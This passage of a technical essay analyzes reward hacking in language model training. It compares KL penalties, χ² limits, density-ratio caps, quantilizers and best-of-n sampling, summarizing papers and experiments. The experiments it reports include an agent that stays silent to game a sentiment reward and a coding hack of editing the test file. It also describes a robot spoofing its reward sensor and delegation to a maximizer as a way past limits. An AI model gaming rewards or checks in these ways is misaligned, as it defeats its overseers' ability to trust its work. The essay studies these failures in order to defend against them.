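An error outside the exponential budget leaves a weaker guarantee only if subtracting some finite constant brings it inside. Whether such a constant exists depends on how quickly large errors become rare. For three examples, the constant is:

| Reward error under the reference policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
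| Exponential, average 0.05 | 0.07 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Power law, exceeding *x* with chance (0.05/*x*)³ | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The constant is finite for the normal error at every β, and for the exponential error only if β is above the error's average size. It is never finite for the power law because the power law is *heavy-tailed*, which means that for every positive *t*, e^(*tx*) times the chance of an error above *x* grows without limit as *x* increases. Errors above *x* contribute at least e^(*x*/β) times that chance to the exponential average. This is the same product with *t* = 1/β, so the average is infinite for every β.

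A language model with a limit on response length has finitely many responses, so the reward errors on them can't strictly be heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore calls an error effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. A pass/fail check can't produce such an error, since it overrates a response by at most one point. But a one-point error may still exceed the budget. At β = 0.1, the set contains a one-point error on a response only if the reference policy gives that response less than once in 22,000 tries. At β = 0.01, the threshold is once in about 10⁴³ tries.

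### High proxy reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

The construction is simple. Suppose that the proxy reward exceeds *x* with chance 1/*x*³ for *x* above 1, so that its average is 1.5. Choose a high threshold *t* and raise the total probability of responses above it from 1/*t*³ to 1/*t*^0.8, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold alone. The results are:

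| Threshold | Probability above it, before and after | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest possible rise in average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹², 0.06% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸, 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The responses above the three thresholds have log ratios of about 10, 20 and 30, while their rewards start at 100, 10,000 and a million. Because the log ratio grows so much more slowly than the reward, the policy can give these responses ever more rarely and still gain. The last column is in standard deviations and assumes that the true reward is normally distributed under the reference policy. The average true reward can then rise by at most √(2 KL) standard deviations. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives this bound from the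 same inequality that gives the budget.

The penalized score therefore has no maximum at any β. Along this sequence of policies, the proxy reward grows without limit, while the penalty approaches zero and the true reward approaches the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The result requires the true reward to have a light tail, but does not require the error to be independent of the true reward. The argument applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a token-by-token policy can reproduce any distribution over finished texts.

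These policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about systems that cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target. Once hacks receive enormous rewards, a policy with limited divergence gets more reward by keeping its hacks than by improving its other responses.

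### Light tails are not enough

For light-tailed errors, the same paper proves a favorable result. Suppose that the true reward and the error are independent under the reference policy, that both have light tails, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Then the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. (The theorem as printed leaves out independence, though the discussion around it makes the condition clear. The tails also have to fall faster than any exponential, or no best policy exists at small β.)

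This result depends mainly on the error being independent of the true reward. The best policy's factor of exp(proxy reward/β) is exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). If the true reward and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward, so that distribution is the same as with a perfect proxy at the same β. The error only increases the KL divergence.

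Without independence, even a light-tailed error that averages zero at every level of true reward can do serious damage. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses. For those with a true reward between −1 and 1, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. If we accept only responses with a proxy reward above 1, the average true reward rises from 0 to about 0.74. With a threshold of 4, it falls back to about 0.32, because nearly all responses that score so high are mediocre ones with lucky errors. As the threshold grows further, the average slowly approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but either way it is finite, whereas with independence it would be infinite.)

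### Measuring the tails

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference policy.

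These are distributions of rewards, not errors. A light-tailed reward still suggests a light-tailed error, because a heavy tail in the error would show up in the reward unless another heavy tail cancelled it. The sample size is a more serious limitation, since a sample of 16,000 texts can easily miss an overrated response that training at β = 0.1 will make common.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. A policy would gain little from using the best one they found. Llama gives it a log probability of about −1,340, so using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and they don't rule out others that would give more reward for the same divergence.

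Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of a heavy tail, they raised the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores enormous. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the proxy reward kept rising as divergence increased, while a stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. Penalties related to the χ² divergence, which weigh large probability ratios more heavily, avoided the collapse.

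Their second experiment used unmodified rewards and trained a small model to attack a reward model. The reward model received the small model's token IDs directly, without the prompt and without first decoding them to text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and another reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. This setup differs greatly from ordinary RLHF, and the tail was measured under the attacking policy during training, whereas the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy. Still, the experiment shows that rewards can look harmless in a random sample but much less so once a policy searches for high ones.

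### The rise and fall of the true reward

The best-known measurements of what happens when a policy exploits a reward model predate the tail tests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, so that they could measure this stand-in for true reward as often as they liked. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning and, separately, by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

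In both cases the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R=d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{(best-of-}n\text{)},\qquad R=d\,(a-b\log d)\quad\text{(reinforcement learning)},$$

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants that depend on the proxy. The peaks are at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had smoothly better constants. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was hardly better than chance.

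The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to *d*. Normally distributed rewards would produce this pattern, whereas a heavy tail would make the best of *n* scores grow much faster, so these measurements also point to light tails. But independent light-tailed noise can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the gold reward and the noise were independent and normal, the gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of each increase in the proxy, equal to its share of the total variance. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest dependence: the policies with the highest errors may have features that are bad in themselves, though why they would is still an open question.

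Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, training settled at a smaller divergence from the reference policy, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no better, so the effect resembled stopping early. The proxy reward at a given divergence was higher, as it should be in theory, because the penalty finds the policy with the highest proxy reward for its distance from the reference. In these runs the extra proxy reward was all error, since the gold reward did not rise with it. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and they made the comparison with only one size of policy and reward model.

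### Later measurements

The same curve appeared in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

Newer work finds the pattern with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with a weaker model as judge, and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps on questions not used in training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21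 points from its peak. A judge with a fixed bias could not cause this, because a constant error would change all its scores by the same amount and leave the trend unchanged.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimizing an imperfect proxy can make true reward rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's error relates to the behavior that optimization favors.

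How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much data went into the reward model. Aouad and colleagues model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards, and prove that *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K* can support a gain of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. (A factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another goes inside the logarithm.) Divergence beyond about log *M* can't bring further improvement, so it only adds exposure to errors. The limit rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%.

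They tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold reward each proxy could reach, though plain log *M* fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern held even when noise flipped a third of the preference labels. They selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one, which matches the theory of the KL penalty but leaves out any effects of training. Engineers can still use the results to choose a divergence limit from the size of their dataset, which the exponential budget alone doesn't let them do.

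### Is the reference policy safe?

How well the penalty works depends on its reference policy. An entropy bonus, for instance, amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, which gives gibberish the same probability as sensible text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the bonus with an ordinary KL penalty on Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With a well-tuned KL penalty, training was stable and the policy stayed close to the instruction-following model. Training with the entropy bonus was fragile, and at the highest learning rate every model soon overoptimized, whatever the size of the bonus.

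An instruction-following model is a much better reference, but it only imitates the demonstrators, the people who wrote the text it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action. The training data can't rule the action out, so the imitator takes it once in 1,000 tries. The demonstrators' divergence from the imitator, which is what training an imitator minimizes, is only 0.001. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of 6.9 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the demonstrators. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this policy is only 0.69 points.

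More careful imitation makes this problem harder to avoid, because an imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately must leave some probability for behavior it has never seen when it faces an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts reward-seeking behavior. If the switch takes 20 more bits to describe, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Past data can't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a divergence of at most about 14 nats over its entire lifetime.

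At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for 14 nats is 1.4 points of reward. An agent that can earn an undeserved point at every step makes up for that penalty in two steps. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a real model. An agent based on Mixtral-8x7B played a teacher in a conversation, and the original Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was a sentiment model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a good strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything, so they set a hard limit on the total divergence for each conversation instead.

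With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing as the teacher. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which let more replies fit. It used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After those, the original model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent.

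Even the smaller limit, ten nats, allows behavior that a policy confined to human conversations wouldn't show. It lets the policy always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep silent in response to remarks like the student's. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the policy kept silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. Engineers should therefore watch the total divergence over a whole episode, which matters more as agents work for longer.

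The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but its simplicity doesn't come from maximizing reward, so the claim that reward-seeking policies are generally simple remains untested. The reward was also crude, and few developers would use it.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators assigns to it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator does guarantee staying close to the demonstrators. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large model.

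### Keeping the base model's mix of hacks and correct answers

With a pass/fail check, the KL penalty depends even more directly on the reference policy. Every response that passes gets the same reward, so the best policy multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference policy solves a problem correctly 30% of the time and passes the check with a hack 3% of the time, then one passing response in eleven is a hack, whatever the value of β. When the penalty is weak enough that nearly every response passes, the policy gives correct answers 91% of the time and hacks 9% of the time, about triple the reference policy's rate for each.

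Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how actual training departs from this in *Wrong the Same Way*. They used 64 multiplication problems, few enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly, and a network with about 100,000 parameters. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer, a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and hacks made up about 13% of its accepted answers.

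Without a penalty, the outcome depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut the hacks' share from 13% to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97%. Because all problems share the same parameters, rejections of an answer on other problems also made it less likely on the problem that accepted it. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, there were no such rejections. The hacks' share then averaged 16%, with wide variation between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the outcome no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

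Adding a KL penalty pulled the network back toward the original mix. Where training had suppressed the hacks, a penalty weight of β = 0.3 restored them to their original share and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The restored hacks account for part of this loss. Another part would occur even without hacks, because at this weight passing the check multiplies an answer's relative probability by only 28, so the network still gives some answers that fail. As Li and colleagues put it, the penalty helps only if the original mix is better than the one training would reach.

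We don't know whether this happens in large models. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the network's earlier training, and a shared hack in their setup is one identical string. In a coding agent, a shared hack would be a method that works on many tasks, such as editing the test file.

### Training without the penalty

Many engineers who train on verifiable rewards now omit the KL term, and Li and colleagues describe a small or absent term as common in practice. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on distributionally robust regret, cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who removed the term when training on long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues argued that a large divergence from the initial model need not be a problem if it supports better reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not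 correct the reward.

In terms of the budget, setting β = 0 means assuming that the proxy overrates nothing, apart from a constant. That is a strong assumption about any automatic check, but removing the penalty may be less risky than it sounds, because other parts of training also hold the policy back. PPO and related algorithms limit how far each update can move the policy from a recent version. Gao and colleagues found that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. If the penalty mainly acts like early stopping, engineers can instead stop training early, provided that they have an independent measure of quality for deciding when.

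Others keep the penalty but change the reference policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) periodically reset it to the current policy during RLHF. They got better results than with a weaker penalty and the original reference, and also tested lowering β in stages as an alternative. In theory, all of these methods should reach the same policy. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so the best policy after five stages is the one that a single stage with β/5 would give. The advantage of resetting must therefore come from how training reaches the final policy, since that policy is protected against the same set of errors in each case.

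## What do other limits on distance from a reference policy assume?

The KL penalty gives a guarantee only if the reward error has a finite exponential average under the reference policy. Other limits on distance assume less about the error. A limit on the χ² divergence requires a finite variance, and a *density-ratio cap*, which limits how many times more probable any response may become, requires only a finite average. However, both restrict more tightly how much the policy can raise the probability of responses the reference policy rarely gives, including good ones.

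### What each limit requires of the error

Let *w*(*y*) be the density ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*). The average error under the trained policy equals the average of *w* times *e* under the reference policy, so we need to know how large the second average can get.

With a cap, *w* is never more than *C*. Let *e*⁺ be the error where the proxy overrates a response and zero elsewhere. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e^{+}]\;\le\;C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{+}].$$

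The χ² divergence is the average of (*w* − 1)² under the reference policy. Since *w* averages one, moving from the reference policy to π changes the average error by the average of (*w* − 1)(*e* − *ē*), where *ē* is the average error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\;\le\;\bar e+\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the error, again under the reference policy. For KL, the algebra that produced the exponential budget gives

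$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\,e(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Two power laws separate the three limits. In each, the error is always above 1 and exceeds *x* with the chance given. The entries are the largest average error that a policy within the limit can have:

| Chance of an error above *x* | Average under the reference | KL at most 1 | χ² at most 1 | Cap of 10 |
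|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*x*³ | 1.5 | No bound | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1/*x*^1.5 | 3 | No bound | No bound | 13.9 |

The first error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a χ² limit controls it, although no KL limit does. The second has infinite variance, and only the cap controls it. Under the cap, the worst policy puts all its probability on the 10% of responses with the largest errors.

Kwa and colleagues' policies reach high proxy rewards at almost no KL divergence, but their χ² divergence grows from about 630 to about 250 million as the reward threshold rises from 100 to a million. This is because χ² divergence averages the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

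A χ² penalty works as well as a hard limit here. With weight β, the penalized reward overstates the true reward by at most *ē* + σ_e²/(4β), which is finite whenever the variance of the error is finite. The earlier table of errors that no KL weight covers includes a power law with an average error of 0.075. For that power law, the bound is 0.08 at β = 0.1 and 0.12 at β = 0.01.

The limits are also nested. A cap of *C* on the probability ratio keeps χ² to at most *C* − 1, and a χ² limit keeps KL to at most log(1 + χ²), but neither implication holds in reverse.

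### One hack under three limits

Suppose that the reference policy gives a certain hack once in 1,000 responses, and that training raises this as far as the limit allows. If the hack's probability goes from *p* to *a*, the two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}=a\log\frac{a}{p}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(a-p)^2}{p(1-p)} .$$

Solving for *a* gives:

| Limit | Hack rate | KL | χ² | Density ratio of the hack |
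|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 1 | 22% | 1 | 48 | 221 |
| χ² at most 1 | 3.3% | 0.08 | 1 | 33 |
| Cap of 10 | 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 | 10 |

It would be a mistake to conclude that KL is seven times as permissive as χ². The budgets are not in a common currency, and nothing makes one unit of KL correspond to one unit of χ² or to a cap of 10. (Some authors also halve the χ² divergence. Under their definition, a budget of 1 allows 4.6%.)

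A fairer comparison sets all three limits so that each allows this hack exactly 1% of the time, then applies them to hacks of other frequencies:

| Hack rate under the reference | KL at most 0.014 | χ² at most 0.081 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15% | 19% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.21% | 0.029% | 0.001% |

The cap is by far the strictest of these limits against rare hacks but the weakest against common ones, since it lets a response that the reference policy gives a tenth of the time become the only response. Choosing among these limits therefore also means choosing which hacks to guard against. A cap suits an engineer who has checked the reference policy's ordinary behavior and is worried about responses it almost never gives.

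### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* is the policy with the highest expected proxy reward under a density-ratio cap. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarized the paper in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer ranks responses by proxy reward, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the reference policy's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their reference probabilities. At *q* = 1 it is the reference policy, and as *q* shrinks it approaches the policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. Taylor's work concerned actions of any kind, and the reference might be the distribution of actions a person would take.

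Every response that survives becomes 1/*q* times as probable, apart from one at the boundary that may gain less. For any cost *c* that is never negative, the quantilizer's average cost is therefore

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q}\,c(y)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

Sampling from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much expected harm as following the reference policy, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. This is the method's main attraction, because the harms that designers leave out of a reward are usually ones they didn't think of.

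No other policy with the same protection does better on the proxy than the quantilizer. Suppose a policy's average cost must be at most 1/*q* times the reference policy's for every possible cost. One possible cost is zero everywhere except on a single response, where it equals one over that response's reference probability. Its average is one under the reference policy and *w* under the new policy, so *w* cannot exceed 1/*q*. This holds for every response, so the cost condition is equivalent to capping *w* at 1/*q*. Under that cap, the proxy reward is highest when the responses the proxy rates best get as much probability as allowed, and that policy is the quantilizer.

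The cap also has an exact threat model. Let the adversary choose any error that never underrates a response and averages at most *k* under the reference policy. The worst choice puts the whole error on the response with the largest density ratio, so

$$\min_{e\,\ge\,0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]\le k}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-e]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-k\,\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

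If all responses are equally common under the reference policy, this adversary is the one from the first section, who could remove a fixed total number of points. Among policies with the same largest ratio, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward, so some quantilizer has the highest worst-case reward of any policy.

The right *q* depends on *k*. If the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, the quantilizer's average proxy reward is 1 − *q*/2, and its guaranteed true reward is 1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*. With *k* = 0.005, the best choice is *q* = 0.1, which guarantees 0.90. Both *q* = 1 and *q* = 0.01 guarantee only 0.495. But if *k* is 0.05, *q* = 0.1 guarantees 0.45, no more than the reference policy does.

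Demski and Garrabrant object that nobody has said how to estimate this average error or where to get a trusted reference distribution. They describe *q* as a knob that appears to improve performance while increasing risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure".

### Where quantilizers fail

The cost bound is a multiple of the reference policy's cost, so it gives little protection if the reference policy is unsafe. If the reference policy does something disastrous once in 100 tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could do it every time. The same applies to reference policies that imitate people. Cohen and colleagues argued that such imitators must assign some probability to actions that no person took.

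A second weakness is repetition, which MIRI lists among the cases where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the caps multiply. A language model that may at most double the probability of each token can make a 100-token response about 10³⁰ times more probable. If the harms of separate decisions simply add up, the total is still at most the one-decision factor times the reference policy's total. That bound no longer holds when the harm depends on the combination of decisions, as it usually does in text, where each word is harmless by itself. Quantilizing whole responses or whole plans avoids the problem but requires ranking them.

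The guarantee also assumes that the proxy doesn't underrate responses by much. Suppose half of all ordinary actions lose 100 points and the other half gain 100, for reasons the proxy doesn't capture. The average error is zero, yet a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 may keep only the losing half. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the proxy may underrate a response by up to *c*, the guaranteed reward at *q* = 0.1 falls by another 9*c*. If the proxy may underrate responses without limit, large hidden gains can offset large hidden losses in the average, and quantilizers have no guarantee. The best guarantee then comes from copying the reference policy or, when there is a limit on how much the proxy can overrate a response, possibly from maximizing the proxy.

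Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy reward that can be hacked. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, but the true score measured how far and how long it hopped. In another, a car that had to reach a finish line earned proxy reward for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top fraction of human demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward.

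Quantilizers beat a reinforcement learning agent, which hacked the proxy, in all three games. Imitating all the demonstrations was a harder baseline, and quantilizers clearly beat it only in the hopping robot game, at *q* = 0.01, or about 38 of 3,835 demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two games, one of which was pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey therefore overstates the results in the abstract by claiming that quantilization outperforms the baselines. The shortfall is partly because a network trained on a few dozen demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

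An agent that can build other agents might also escape the limit by delegating to a maximizer. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a successor. MIRI answers that it will seldom delegate if delegation is bizarre under the reference distribution. The cap means the agent delegates at most 1/*q* times as often as the reference does, so this protection also depends on how rarely the reference delegates.

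### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to agents whose observed reward may be false in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward.

They first prove that some assumption about the errors is unavoidable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every true reward function and every pattern of corruption, there is an opposite world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption produces the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its gains in one are losses in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, the robot might suspect that the shower's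 reward is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could equally be the false one.

Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states. They don't assume that observed and true rewards differ by at most some small amount, because all their examples violate that assumption. Suppose that 100 states have true rewards of at least 0.9 but less than 1, all observed correctly, and ten corrupt states have a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. A maximizer goes to one of the ten corrupt states. An agent that picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 picks a corrupt one about 9% of the time. This works when good states far outnumber corrupt ones. It also requires that the agent can reach the state it picks and stay there, which Everitt and colleagues assume for simplicity and acknowledge is rarely true.

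### Best-of-*n* sampling is a cap of *n*

Best-of-*n* sampling, which engineers already use, is closely related to the quantilizer. It can return a response only if at least one of the *n* draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the response's reference probability. This caps the increase in any response's probability at a factor of *n*, whatever the proxy reward. A top-scoring hack that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 responses appears in just under 1% of results at *n* = 10 and in 63% at *n* = 1,000.

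Best-of-*n* stays closer to the reference policy than a quantilizer under the same cap. At *n* = 10, the quantilizer samples only from the top tenth of responses, while 35% of best-of-*n* responses fall outside it. Best-of-*n* has a χ² divergence of about 4.3, against 9 for the quantilizer, and a KL divergence of 1.4, against 2.3. Best-of-*n* is also much easier to run, since it only needs samples and a reward model.

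*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which further selection distorts the output without raising the true reward. It also introduces Best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws a random number of responses and closely approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. Its cap is the average number of draws, so a method designed to imitate the KL-penalized policy also has the guarantee that a cap provides, at least for that number of draws. The guarantee doesn't determine the hacking threshold, which depends on how the proxy reward relates to the true reward.

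### Why χ² suits a learned reward

The cap relies on an assumption about an average cost that perhaps nobody has measured. For a learned reward model, theory provides some information about the variance of the error, so χ² is the natural measure of distance. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) based a training method on this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

The reference policy usually supplies the responses that people compare, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons has small errors on average for similar responses. If *n* is now the number of comparisons, the average squared error in reward differences, ε², shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. This average can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. For example, a one-point error on one response in 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average.

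The policy will be judged on its own responses, though. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as before, Huang and colleagues show that the average error there is at most about

$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A reward model with ε = 0.1 under the reference policy thus has an average error of at most about 0.3 under a policy with a χ² divergence of 8. KL has no comparable formula, because the average squared error only weakly constrains the exponential average.

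Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-preference optimization (*χPO*), changes one line of DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of the density ratio as the implied reward, while χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm. (It also clips extreme differences.) This amounts to adding a χ² penalty, defined with a factor of one half, to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 1 + 1/β times as probable as it was under the reference policy, whereas the KL penalty alone permits a factor of up to e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

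The earlier hack, which the reference policy gives once in 10,000 responses and the proxy overrates by one point, shows how much this matters. Under the best policy for each penalty, its share of responses is:

| β | KL penalty | KL and χ² penalties together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.045% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.088% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 0.96% |

The hack's probability no longer jumps suddenly, because it now grows roughly in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially. But if the reference policy gives a correct answer once in 10,000 responses, the limit holds that answer back just as much.

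The theoretical gain concerns how much data the method needs. Take any policy we would like to match, and let *C* be one plus its χ² divergence under the usual definition. Leaving out constants, χPO falls short of it by at most

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from excessive caution, and the third is the loss from exploiting errors. With ε = 0.01 and *C* = 4, setting β = 0.005 makes all three terms 0.02. The only policy in the formula is the one we want to match. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could have learned, so the data must cover even bad policies well.

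Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two others each appear once in 2*n* responses. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the data may include neither, so the reward model may confuse them. The fourth is common and also has a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons and a reward model that has confused the two rare responses, DPO at β = 0.07 gives the bad rare response half the time. At β = 0.14, it gives the safe response 94% of the time, so a well-chosen weight limits the damage here. χPO at β = 0.03 gives the safe response 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail whatever the weight.

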